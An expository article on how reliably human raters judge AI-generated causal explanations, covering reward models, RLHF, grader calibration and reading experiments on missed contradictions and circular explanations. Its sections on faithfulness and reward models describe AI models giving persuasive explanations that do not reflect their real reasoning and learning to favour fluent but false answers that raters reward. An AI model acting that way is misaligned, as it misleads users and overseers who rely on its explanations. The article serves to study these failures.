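# Human Evaluation of AI Explanations and the Reliability of Human Feedback on Causal Claims

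## What raters judge and how their judgments are used

Companies and researchers who build AI systems ask people, usually called raters, to judge the quality of what the systems write. Raters may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary chatbot users. Much of the text they judge gives reasons for a fact, an answer or something the system has just done. Developers use the ratings to train new models, to rank models against one another and to check the automatic graders that now do some of the rating. These uses all assume that raters can tell a true explanation from a false one that reads equally well.

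Suppose a chatbot writes, "A diver's bubbles grow as they rise because water pressure increases towards the surface." The bubbles do grow, but the reason is backwards, since water pressure falls towards the surface. The sentence is still short and grammatical and uses the right vocabulary, so a reader who half remembers that bubbles and pressure are connected may well accept it.

The correct explanation starts with water pressure, which rises by about one atmosphere for every ten metres of depth, according to NOAA's *Outta Gas* (2007), a lesson plan from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. A diver is under three atmospheres at 20 metres (two from the water, one from the air above it) and one at the surface. At constant temperature, a gas's volume is inversely proportional to the pressure on it. In the NOAA Diving Center's example, a balloon holding a quarter of a cubic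 foot of air at three atmospheres expands to three quarters of a cubic foot at the surface. Carolina Biological Supply's *SCUBA Diving and Gas Laws* gives a diver's exhaled bubbles as another example. The chatbot's reason, that pressure increases towards the surface, would make the bubbles shrink, which is the opposite of the effect it is supposed to explain. The direction also matters to divers. In NOAA's worked problem, if a diver fills her lungs at 20 metres and holds her breath on the way up, the air in them expands to three times its volume, which would probably kill her.

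### The parts of a causal claim

A causal claim states that one thing brought about another. "X because Y" asserts X (the effect), Y (the reason), and that Y produces X (the link). Paul Kroeger's LibreTexts textbook section, *Because as a two-place operator*, gives a similar linguistic analysis, in which a "because" sentence is true only if both clauses are true and one causes the other. Kroeger shows that asserting the sentence and then denying either clause is a contradiction. In his example, a speaker can't claim that Edward VIII's abdication is why George VI became king and then add that Edward never abdicated.

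A claim can therefore fail in several places, as some variants of the diver sentence show.

| "A diver's bubbles…" | Effect | Reason | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…grow as they rise because water pressure decreases towards the surface" | true | true | true |
| "…grow as they rise because water pressure increases towards the surface" | true | false | false |
| "…grow as they rise because the water gets brighter towards the surface" | true | true | false |
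| "…shrink as they rise because water pressure decreases towards the surface" | false | true | false |

The true sentence and the chatbot's sentence differ by one word. They have the same grammar and tone and almost the same length, so a rater can't identify the false one by its style. The errors also require different kinds of checking. Anyone who has watched a diver can reject the claim that bubbles shrink, but to reject the chatbot's reason, a rater has to recall how pressure changes with depth. The error in the sentence about brightness is harder to catch, because a conscientious rater could look up each clause, find both true, and still miss the error without some idea of how a gas behaves.

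A rater's rejection is also hard to interpret. Kroeger points out that "Arthur didn't marry Susan because she is rich" has two readings. Either her wealth is why he didn't marry her, or he did marry her but for some other reason. A bare "wrong" next to the diver sentence is similarly ambiguous. The rater may be denying that bubbles grow, that pressure increases, or that the two are connected, and most rating forms have no place to record which.

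### Plausibility, truth, consistency and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) define a plausible explanation as one coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and they warn that language models can produce such explanations without getting the facts right. A causal claim is true only if the effect, the reason and the link between them all hold. The diver sentence is false, though many readers find it plausible.

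Consistency is the absence of contradiction, either within a text or between the text and what the reader already knows. The diver sentence does not contradict itself, but it does contradict what most people know from the ache in their ears at the bottom of a swimming pool. If the chatbot had written two lines earlier that pressure rises by an atmosphere for every ten metres of depth, the text would also contradict itself, and a reader who remembered that line could catch the mistake without knowing any physics. A text can be internally consistent and still be false. For example, a chatbot could state that pressure increases towards the surface, add that gases swell under high pressure, and deduce from these two falsehoods that the bubbles grow.

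Faithfulness applies only to explanations of a model's own output, and means that the explanation reports what actually produced that output. For example, a quiz might ask whether a diver's bubbles grow or shrink as they rise. A model picks "grow" and explains that pressure decreases towards the surface. That explanation is true and plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model picked "grow" because that option came first. Another model might pick "grow" because of the mistaken idea that pressure increases towards the surface, and report exactly that. Its explanation would be faithful even though the physics is wrong.

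*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Its example of the danger is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation is faithful.

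A physicist can check the diver sentence against the world, but no one can tell from reading it whether it is faithful to what went on inside the model. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) states that human evaluations mostly capture persuasiveness, and that participant studies are a poor way to measure how well an explanation represents a model's reasoning. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions of these tests can vary across tasks and models.

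### Forms of feedback

Raters record their judgments in a few standard ways. A *score* is a mark for one output on its own, such as 4 out of 5. A *preference comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs is better. A *thumbs up or down*, the form most familiar to chatbot users, is a single yes or no.

Small choices in the design of the rating form change the data. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert contrasts a five-point comparison scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models, which had no tie and so forced raters to lean one way. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found that some developers collected rankings of groups of answers, some collected scores and then rankings,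 and some asked raters to choose between two answers. Whichever format they use, developers often reduce the results to pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", which no longer show whether the chosen answer was barely better or far better.

A stored comparison consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It does not record whether either answer is true, and it usually does not record the rater's reason for choosing one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In a made-up comparison from Lambert's lecture, an annotator prefers "Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower" to plain "Paris". The recorded preference does not show whether the annotator checked the date.

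Forms with separate questions do better in principle, although a lot depends on the wording. *WIKIWHY* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 9,000 "why" questions from Wikipedia, with human-written explanations. A panel of three undergraduates then judged explanations by language models on a true/false form. "Fluency" meant that the explanation had no mechanical mistakes, "validity" that it made logical sense and contained no illogical or untrue conclusions, and "correctness" that it was "both complete and satisfying". On a sample of 50, the panel marked 100% of the explanations by GPT-3, a leading model of the time, as fluent, 96% as valid and 66% as correct.

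The 66% marked "correct" is the share of explanations that satisfied a reader, though someone who saw only the label might take it for the share that were true. Much of the shortfall seems to have come from explanations that said too little. Ho and colleagues report that a typical failure restated the cause and the effect without explaining how one led to the other. In a harder condition, where GPT-3 had to supply the cause as well as explain it, the panel marked only 14% as correct but still found 72% valid and 90% fluent. A model can start from the wrong cause and reason from it sensibly. The diver sentence would pass on fluency. It should fail on validity, but only if the rater notices that the pressure is reversed. A rater who misses this could honestly mark the sentence "correct", because it gives a reason that satisfies them.

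Lambert gives the usual argument for collecting judgments, which is that people find judging far easier than writing and can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. He adds that developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with poems or the question of which explanation is clearer. Causal claims do not fit this case well. The question about the bubbles has a right answer, but the comparison form presents it as a matter of taste.

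### From judgments to reward models

One major use of preference comparisons is to train a *reward model*, which is a model that predicts raters' preferences and whose scores then help to train another model. The standard method comes from a statistical formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer gets a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

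P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The developer trains the reward model on a large number of comparisons, adjusting it until the answers that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected.

Suppose 100 raters compare the diver sentence with its corrected version, and 70 of them prefer the false one, perhaps because "increases" sounds right next to "grow". The gap in reward scores that best fits these judgments is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85, in favour of the false sentence. A reward model that produces this gap has correctly learned what raters prefer.

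The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and there is no score at which an explanation counts as true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the difference between a proxy trained from comparisons and an absolute measuring device. Each score also combines everything that influenced the raters, so an explanation's truth is only one factor among many. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among these factors, along with the rater's own psychology and the interface.

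*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses these scores to train a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems. A developer collects comparisons of the language model's answers and fits a reward model to them. The language model then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) calls a "KL penalty". This keeps the model from producing strange text that scores highly. A related method, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the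 chosen and rejected answers. If raters prefer fluent but false reasons, the model can learn that preference through either method.

### Ranking models and checking graders

Comparisons are also used to rank models. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two models' answers to the same prompt and lets them pick one or declare a tie. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn thousands of these votes into a ranking by giving each model a score, instead of each answer. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling this kind of testing to companies. A model that gives convincing but wrong reasons rises in the ranking when visitors don't notice the errors.

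The remaining, less visible use of human judgments is to check a *model grader*, a language model that takes the place of a human rater. Developers often use model graders because human rating is slow and expensive. They compare the grader's judgments with human judgments on a sample, and if the two match well enough, they use the grader to judge far more text than people could.

Researchers did the same with simpler automatic measures before model graders became common. Ho and colleagues wanted to score explanations by their similarity to a human-written reference. They asked three students whether each machine explanation resembled the reference and whether it was a valid or correct explanation. The two judgments were closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is perfect), but the automatic score's correlation with the students' similarity judgments was only 0.35. The researchers used the students'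 judgments both to test the score and to set its cut-off.

When the human verdicts are wrong, this arrangement penalizes correct judgments by the grader. If the raters accepted the diver sentence, a grader's correct rejection of it counts as an error, and a developer who tunes the grader to match the raters better will train it to accept the sentence.

### Sensitivity and response bias

To measure how accurately raters judge outputs, researchers need outputs that have been independently verified as correct or wrong. When raters accept or reject each output, the *hit rate* is the share of correct outputs a rater accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs the rater accepts. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a rater who accepts every output has a perfect hit rate but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

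Psychologists combine the two in a measure called *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) - z(false-positive rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means that the rater accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and higher values mean that the rater distinguishes them better. *Response bias* is a rater's general tendency to accept or reject outputs, whether or not they are correct.

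Suppose raters judge answers first without explanations and then with them. The explanations raise the hit rate from 60% to 75%, but they also raise the false-positive rate from 50% to 66%.

| | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 50% | 66% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Outputs accepted, if half are correct | 55% | 70.5% |
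| Accuracy, if half are correct | 55% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, if 80% are correct | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy, if 20% are correct | 52% | 42% |

The difference is 0.253 − 0 = 0.253 for the bare answers and 0.674 − 0.412 = 0.262 for the explained answers, so the raters' ability to separate right from wrong barely changed. Their response bias shifted, and they accept far more answers, both right and wrong, when the answers come with explanations.

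The bottom rows show why accuracy alone can mislead. The explanation would seem to improve accuracy by about nine points in a study where most outputs were correct, and to lower it by about ten in a study where most were wrong, even though raters were equally able to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones in both. The problem is especially severe in experiments that report only how often people agreed with a correct AI answer, because they leave out false positives entirely.

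In preference comparisons, a rater's general credulity cancels out because it benefits both explanations equally. With a d′ of 0.26, standard signal detection theory predicts that the rater will pick the true explanation over the false one about 57% of the time, if the two don't differ in any other way that affects the choice. Usually they do. If the false explanation is longer or sounds more confident, and the rater likes that, the comparison will favour it regardless of how credulous the rater is.

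### Agreement and accuracy

Often there is no answer key, so developers measure how often raters give the same verdict, and some treat high agreement as a sign of good data. Agreement does give some information about accuracy, because when two raters give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. A pair who disagree on 30% of items therefore cannot average better than 85% accuracy.

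But that is only an upper limit. If ten raters read the diver sentence, think of bubbles and pressure, and all accept it, their agreement is 100% but their accuracy is zero. Statistics that only compare raters with each other can't reveal this error, because all the raters share it.

Adding raters does not necessarily help, either. A majority vote removes many mistakes when raters err on different items, but it can make *systematic error*, which leans the same way across raters, more frequent. Suppose the 66% false-positive rate from the example above applies to the diver sentence and the raters judge independently. One rater accepts the sentence 66% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 73% of the time, and a majority of nine accepts it 84% of the time.

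## Reading experiments: how often people notice contradictions and unsupported reasons

Psychologists studied how people check what they read long before people rated chatbots. In a typical experiment, they write a short text, plant an error at a known point and measure whether readers react. They can then count how often readers miss the error, which is harder to do when raters judge AI explanations because researchers often don't know where the errors are.

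### Slower reading without awareness

A common design is the *contradiction paradigm*, in which researchers time how long people spend on a sentence that conflicts with an earlier one. Richter and Singer (2017) give the example of a story from a 1993 study by Albrecht and O'Brien, in which Mary is a vegetarian and later orders a cheeseburger. People take longer to read the sentence about the order when it conflicts with what they know about Mary than when it doesn't, and they often read the next sentence more slowly too.

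Several sentences about other things separate the two facts, so the delay suggests that readers retrieved the early fact and compared the new one with it. Researchers call this checking of new text against earlier text and prior knowledge *validation*. Participants do it while reading for the story, without being told to.

Readers can check a statement only against what they have in mind at the time. Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues (2015), in *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, gave stories to 192 Dutch schoolchildren aged 8 to 13. Some of the stories contained a contradiction about a cause. The children slowed down at it when the conflicting sentences were next to each other, but not when four neutral sentences came between them. They could evidently compare two statements about causes as long as the earlier one was still fresh. Adults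 often notice a contradiction even when the sentences are separated, as the vegetarian story shows, but they too depend on retrieving the earlier statement from memory.

However, slower reading doesn't show that the reader noticed anything. *Text validation* (Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit, 2023) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, people read at their own pace and slowed down at the contradictory sentences and the sentences that followed. In the second, people judged whether the sentences were consistent with the story, and they overlooked almost half of the contradictions. In the third, people answered explicit questions made from the same sentences, and this time they did about as well on the contradictory items as on the consistent ones.

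Singer and colleagues conclude that the people in the second experiment had taken in the conflicting information and still overlooked the conflict. The last result supports this, because a direct question should not have helped readers much if they had simply forgotten the early fact.

### How many contradictions attentive readers miss

Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, repeated the judgment task in three preregistered online experiments. In one story, Henry and Arthur walk through a park and watch some men playing cards. About 70 words later, Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. The consistent version differs by only one word, with the men playing chess instead of cards. Participants read the story one sentence at a time and pressed one of two keys to indicate whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. The instructions included a sample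 story with its contradiction marked and explained, so they knew what to look for.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 230 people through the online platform Prolific and excluded 50, including 37 who did badly on attention checks. The remaining 180 read 20 stories each, half of which contained a contradiction. They accepted 96% of the consistent target sentences and 43% of the contradictory ones. Because these readers had passed attention checks, a rating project without such checks should probably expect worse results. Seven readers pressed the "consistent" key for every sentence, but excluding them would lower the share of missed contradictions only to about 41%.

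In the terms used for raters, 96% is the hit rate and 43% the false-positive rate, which gives a high sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a reader with this sensitivity and no bias toward either answer would accept about 17% of the contradictory sentences and reject about 17% of the consistent ones. Much of the failure therefore looks like response bias. People could tell the sentences apart fairly well, but they needed a lot of evidence before calling one inconsistent.

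The stories averaged about 16 sentences, so only around one sentence in 30 was contradictory, and neither practice story contained an error. Frick and Schüler acknowledge that people could have learned from this to answer "consistent" by default.

The experiments also tested whether pictures help. In the first, some readers saw a drawing of the card game above the sentence that mentioned it, which the researchers expected to make the later chess game stand out. In the second and third, some stories mentioned only "a game", and only the drawing showed that it was a card game.

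| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 180 | 276 | 233 |
| Missed: contradiction within the text, no picture | 44% | 38% | 35% |
| Missed: contradiction within the text, early detail also pictured | 42% | 39% | 32% |
| Missed: contradiction between picture and text only | – | 58% | 44% |
| Target sentence rejected although nothing contradicted it (no picture) | 5% | 25% | 27% |

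Illustrating the early detail made no reliable difference when the text itself contained the contradiction. When only the picture conflicted with the later sentence, people missed more contradictions. Some participants in the second experiment were unsure whether the pictures counted, so the instructions for the third included a worked example of a picture contradicting a sentence. The miss rate fell from 58% to 44%, but it was still higher than for contradictions within the text.

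Even these figures may overstate how often readers noticed the contradiction. The last row covers stories from the second and third experiments that mentioned "a game" and later "the chess game", with no drawing. These stories contained no contradiction, but people rejected the sentence about a quarter of the time, perhaps because nothing earlier had mentioned chess. Some of the people who rejected it after seeing a drawing of cards may have had the same objection. The drawing raised rejections by 17 percentage points in the second experiment and 29 in the third, and these increases are a better measure of how often people used the drawing.

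According to the paper's abstract, people overlooked at least 40% of inconsistencies in all three experiments. That figure is too high for contradictions within the text in the third experiment, where people missed 32% to 35%. Including the 2023 result, adults who had been asked to look for contradictions within a text missed from about a third to nearly half of them.

Some readers who missed the contradiction may not have made a mistake, since they could reasonably suppose that the men in the park played cards and then chess. To test this, Frick and Schüler ended the first two experiments with a quiz about the content of the stories. For the contradictory stories, readers answered that both games had come up only 9% to 16% of the time, and they named the game mentioned first about two thirds of the time or more. So this interpretation can explain some of the misses but probably not most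 of them. Readers also rarely caught the contradiction late, flagging the sentence after it no more than 8% of the time.

Other readers do seem to forget or reinterpret the conflicting information. In *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, many people who read brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements failed to notice the contradiction. When these readers later recalled the paragraph, they frequently remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. Their comprehension was otherwise normal. The paper's explanation is that they believed too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text or in their prior beliefs. If that is right, a reader who decides early what an explanation means will tend to interpret later sentences to fit.

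### Why a conflict can pass unnoticed

Two accounts of reading may explain how people can react to a contradiction without reporting it. In O'Brien and Cook's *RI-Val model* (2016), three processes run automatically. The words on the page activate related information from earlier in the text and from long-term memory. The reader's mind then links the new material to whatever is active (integration) and checks whether those links fit (validation). Once started, each process runs to completion, even if the reader has moved on to the next sentence.

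Readers move on once the text seems coherent enough, a point O'Brien and Cook call the *coherence threshold*. The check may not produce a result until after that, which would explain why people also slow down on the sentence after a contradiction. A conflict could therefore disturb reading slightly without ever making the reader stop.

The check is also rather crude on this account. It matches patterns, so it responds to the features two ideas share and may not analyse how those features are related. The standard example is the *Moses illusion*, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Moses is similar enough to Noah, as another Old Testament figure, and the rest of the question fits. Frick and Schüler note that people overlook such errors even after a warning.

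The false explanation of the diver's bubbles has a similar structure. "Increases" and "decreases" both describe how pressure changes with depth, and the rest of the sentence fits the topic. A reader who looks only for shared features would find many. To catch the mistake, the reader has to work out whether pressure increases or decreases with depth.

The *two-step model*, from Richter and Maier (2017), puts more weight on what readers do after a conflict is detected. The first step, *epistemic monitoring*, is fast and automatic, much like validation in the RI-Val model. If it detects a conflict, readers may take a second step, *epistemic elaboration*, and deliberately try to resolve it, for example by drawing further inferences. Whether they make this effort depends partly on their *standards of coherence*, meaning how well they need the text to fit together for their purpose in reading it.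 A proofreader should have higher standards than someone reading a story to pass the time.

Richter and Maier developed their model mainly for people reading several documents that disagree, where prior beliefs matter a great deal, not for inconsistencies like a card game that turns into chess. The two accounts are still compatible on the main point, that automatic checking comes first and doesn't guarantee a conscious judgment. Frick and Schüler also cite evidence that reading times and explicit detection of inconsistencies are only weakly associated. A developer therefore couldn't find the errors that raters miss just by looking for sentences where they slowed down.

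Developers also can't rely on raters to know when they have missed something. In 1982, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein described an *illusion of knowing*, in which a reader misses a contradiction in a text but reports understanding the text well. If raters have the same illusion, asking them how confident they are will not reliably identify the explanations they failed to check.

### What a reader must do to check a "because"

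The contradictions discussed so far were between two stated facts, but a false causal explanation often contains no facts that contradict each other. Its error may lie in the claimed link between cause and effect, and the text usually doesn't state the principle behind that link.

Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk (2011), in *Propositional Integration and World-Knowledge Inference*, distinguish two things people do when they read a "because" sentence. In *propositional integration*, they register that the second clause gives the cause of the first, for which the word "because" is enough. In *world-knowledge inference*, they work out the general rule the sentence depends on ("if q, then p" for "p because q") and compare it with what they know.

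For the diver sentence, the rule is that bubbles grow when the pressure on them increases. Anyone who states this rule explicitly and knows a little about gases will see that it is wrong. For "the bubbles grow because the water gets brighter towards the surface", the rule is that brighter water makes bubbles grow, which sounds absurd once stated. A reader who stops at integration never works out the rule. They know that the text gave a reason and could repeat it accurately.

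In 1992, Noordman, Vonk and Kempff tested whether readers take the further step. Noordman and Vonk later described the experiments, with the timings, in a chapter written with colleagues in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*. Participants read short factual texts on subjects they knew little about. One text, about spray cans, contained the sentence "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react with almost no other substance." The rule behind it is that a propellant must not react with the product in the can.

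Half of the time, the text stated this rule beforehand. If readers normally work out the rule at the "because" sentence, they should read that sentence faster when the text has already stated the rule. After the text, participants also had to verify a statement of the rule. Readers who had already worked it out should do this as quickly as readers who had been told.

| Reader's task | What the researchers timed | Rule stated earlier (ms) | Rule not stated (ms) | Reliable difference? |
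|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | Reading the "because" sentence | 3,807 | 3,921 | no |
| Ordinary reading | Verifying the rule afterwards | 2,657 | 2,955 | yes |
| Answer a question about the causal link | Reading the "because" sentence | 4,700 | 5,411 | yes |
| Answer a question about another part | Reading the "because" sentence | 4,243 | 4,014 | no |
| Judge each sentence for consistency | Reading the "because" sentence | 5,478 | 6,093 | yes |
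| Judge each sentence for consistency | Verifying the rule afterwards | 3,594 | 3,867 | no |

In ordinary reading, supplying the rule did not reliably help people read the "because" sentence faster, but it did speed up the verification afterwards. Noordman and colleagues infer that people worked out the rule only when the verification task required it, not as they read.

Having a purpose for reading changed this. When people had a question in mind such as "How do spray cans work?", they read the sentence about 0.7 seconds faster if the text had already given the rule, which suggests that people who hadn't been given the rule were taking time to derive it. There was a similar difference, of about 0.6 seconds, when people judged every sentence for consistency, but not when their question was about a different part of the text.

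The reading times support this interpretation better than the verification times do. The verification gap was 273 milliseconds in the consistency task, which was not statistically reliable, and 298 milliseconds in ordinary reading, which was reliable. Because the two gaps are nearly the same size, it would be risky to conclude from the verification times alone that one group had derived the rule and the other hadn't.

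In a more direct follow-up test, the researchers replaced the stated rule with its opposite. The text now said that propellants *must* combine with the product in the can, then praised chlorine compounds for reacting with almost nothing. Among people who checked the texts for possible improvements, 76% missed the inconsistency, compared with 45% of people who knew there might be one and that they should correct it.

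This experiment comes closer to rating an AI explanation than the ones with stories about vegetarians and chess. The texts were factual, the subject was unfamiliar, and the reason given made no sense in light of the preceding text. Three quarters of the people who were told in general terms to look for improvements did not flag it. The specific warning helped a great deal, but people who received it still missed the problem about as often as people in the later story experiments.

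### Familiar subjects and expert readers

People seem to check causal links they already understand. Cozijn and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 40 Dutch students as they read stories about everyday events, such as a man being late for work because of a traffic jam. When "because" joined the two clauses, students read the middle of the second clause faster than when the clauses were separate sentences (589 milliseconds against 666), but they read its end more slowly (427 against 389). The researchers suggest that "because" helps readers connect the clauses and then prompts them to test the connection. A second experiment with a verification task supported this explanation.

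The slowdown at the end was small and fell just short of significance in one of the statistical tests, though a measure that included rereading showed it more clearly. A bigger limitation here is that every causal link in the study was sensible. The materials had averaged 3.9 out of 4 on a plausibility test. The experiment is evidence that readers apply their knowledge to familiar reasons, but it did not test whether they notice false ones.

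Expertise makes a similar difference. In experiments that Noordman and colleagues review, economists and non-economists read the same economic texts. The economists worked out the causal rules while reading, even where the text left out the word "because". The non-economists, who knew the concepts but not how they were related, did not. Knowing a subject's vocabulary is therefore not enough to make these inferences. This is a problem for rating projects, because a rater who recognises all the terms in an explanation may feel qualified to judge it.

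Readers can also work out the rule without checking whether it is true. Cozijn and colleagues point out that readers who already know the subject can compare the rule with their knowledge, while readers who don't will conclude that it is true, since the writer evidently relied on it, and add it to what they know. This is a good way to learn from a textbook. But a careful reader of the diver sentence who knows nothing about gases would work out that rising pressure makes bubbles grow, and believe it. More effort would make this reader's false belief clearer but wouldn't lead them to object.

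Singer, Harkness and Stewart (1997) and Singer and O'Connell (2003) argued that readers of expository text are less passive than the 1992 results suggest, and do draw such inferences under suitable conditions. Cozijn and colleagues cite the 2003 paper for one of these conditions, an explicit connective such as "because". A connective can't be sufficient, since the spray-can sentence had a "because" and its readers still showed no sign of deriving the rule. The subject also has to be familiar, or the reader has to have a reason to care about the link. The dispute is mostly about how common those conditions are in ordinary reading.

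Singer, Solar and Spear (2017), in *Validating presupposed versus focused text information*, examined whether readers miss errors that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. They found fairly encouraging evidence that readers can check such information successfully. The rule behind an unfamiliar "because" is harder to check, since the reader has to construct it first.

Giving people a purpose doesn't always help either. Joseph, Wonnacott and Nation (2021), in *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, put the comprehension question before the passage for some readers aged 8 to 13 and after it for others. Seeing the question first had a large effect on reading time, but it did not improve overall comprehension in one experiment and made it worse in the other. These readers were children, unlike paid raters or the adult spray-can readers,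 but the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that longer reading means better checking.

### From experiments to paid rating

Paid raters resemble the participants in these experiments in some ways. Many are ordinary adults working through an online platform, which is also how Frick and Schüler found their readers. They often judge text on subjects they don't know well, as the spray-can readers did. Unless most of the explanations they see are bad, they will also spend much of their time approving them, which may encourage the same habit of answering "fine".

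The materials are much less alike. Most of the texts were short stories, and the contradiction was typically one word about an incidental detail, such as whether Arthur watched cards or chess. An error in the central reason of an explanation matters more, and a rater who is trying to follow the argument might be more likely to notice it. But a chatbot's explanation can be long and technical, and the statement that the error contradicts may be several paragraphs back or not in the text. Frick and Schüler's readers always saw the conflicting fact at some point, whereas a rater who reads the diver sentence on its own can check it only against their own knowledge of physics.

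The instructions differ too, probably to the raters' disadvantage. People in the judgment experiments had to judge every sentence for consistency. Raters usually give one overall score or choose between two answers, which is closer to checking a text "for improvements", the instruction under which 76% missed the reversed rule. Frick and Schüler suspect that judging every sentence may tire people out, but it at least makes them consider whether each one is consistent.

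Preference comparisons could make some errors easier to see. If two answers differ on whether pressure increases or decreases towards the surface, the rater can see exactly which fact to look up. The third experiment by Singer and colleagues suggests that people do much better once something directs them to the critical point. But none of the reading experiments tested pairs of explanations, and a comparison can't help when both answers contain the same mistake.

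Incentives are harder to compare. The experiments offered no reward for finding an error, and missing one had little consequence. Paid raters have a reason to read more carefully than the participants did if their employer audits the work and penalises misses, but they have a reason to read faster if they earn a fixed amount per item. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, so neither 43% nor 76% is a sound estimate of how often paid raters accept a bad explanation.

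The direction of the error is likely to carry over better than its size. In Frick and Schüler's first experiment, readers wrongly accepted about ten times as many sentences as they wrongly rejected, and a majority vote would not reliably remove that bias.

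## Judgment experiments: what makes a false causal explanation satisfying

Raters are asked to judge how good an answer is, but seldom to look for contradictions. Psychologists have had people make much the same judgment about explanations with known faults. These experiments help separate the features that make an explanation true or informative from those that only make it satisfying.

### Circular explanations and irrelevant neuroscience

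In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues showed people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation, and asked how satisfying the explanation was. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives a lightly edited version of the materials. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching their point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one is that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Two further versions add that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't help explain why people overestimate.

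Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations as more satisfying than circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of circular explanations but not the experts'. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with neuroscience than without it.

Most later studies find a real but modest effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 participants, that found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience, so showing raters two answers side by side may not protect them from it. It was also stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing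 it was. This suggests that raters are more likely to make the error when the rating form defines a correct explanation as a "satisfying" one, as the form for the Wikipedia "why" questions did.

Väth and colleagues ran their own preregistered experiment online, in which 430 people with varying levels of expertise gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, compared with 0.88 and −0.28 in the original study. People preferred real explanations, but the gap was small given that circular explanations offer no reason. Even some experienced academics rated circular explanations at 2 or 3.

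Väth and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a good explanation had about twice the odds of a higher rating as a circular one. The model's coefficients imply that irrelevant neuroscience also roughly doubled those odds among people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma. This effect shrank with expertise, reached zero somewhere between a science degree and a neuroscience doctorate, and was negative for neuroscience postdocs and lecturers. These figures are approximate because the model assumes that each step up in expertise changes the effect by the same amount.

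The neuroscience didn't sway experts' ratings, but expertise didn't reliably widen the gap between ratings of good and circular explanations. Experts did better in other studies. Väth and colleagues report that in one by Hopkins and colleagues, experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations.

The results also depend on the example. Between 2008 and 2022, Väth and colleagues gave the curse-of-knowledge item to 887 biology and biochemistry students, who each rated one version on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding the neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed that of the circular one (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it). This pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings. In the online experiment, ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and circular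 explanations.

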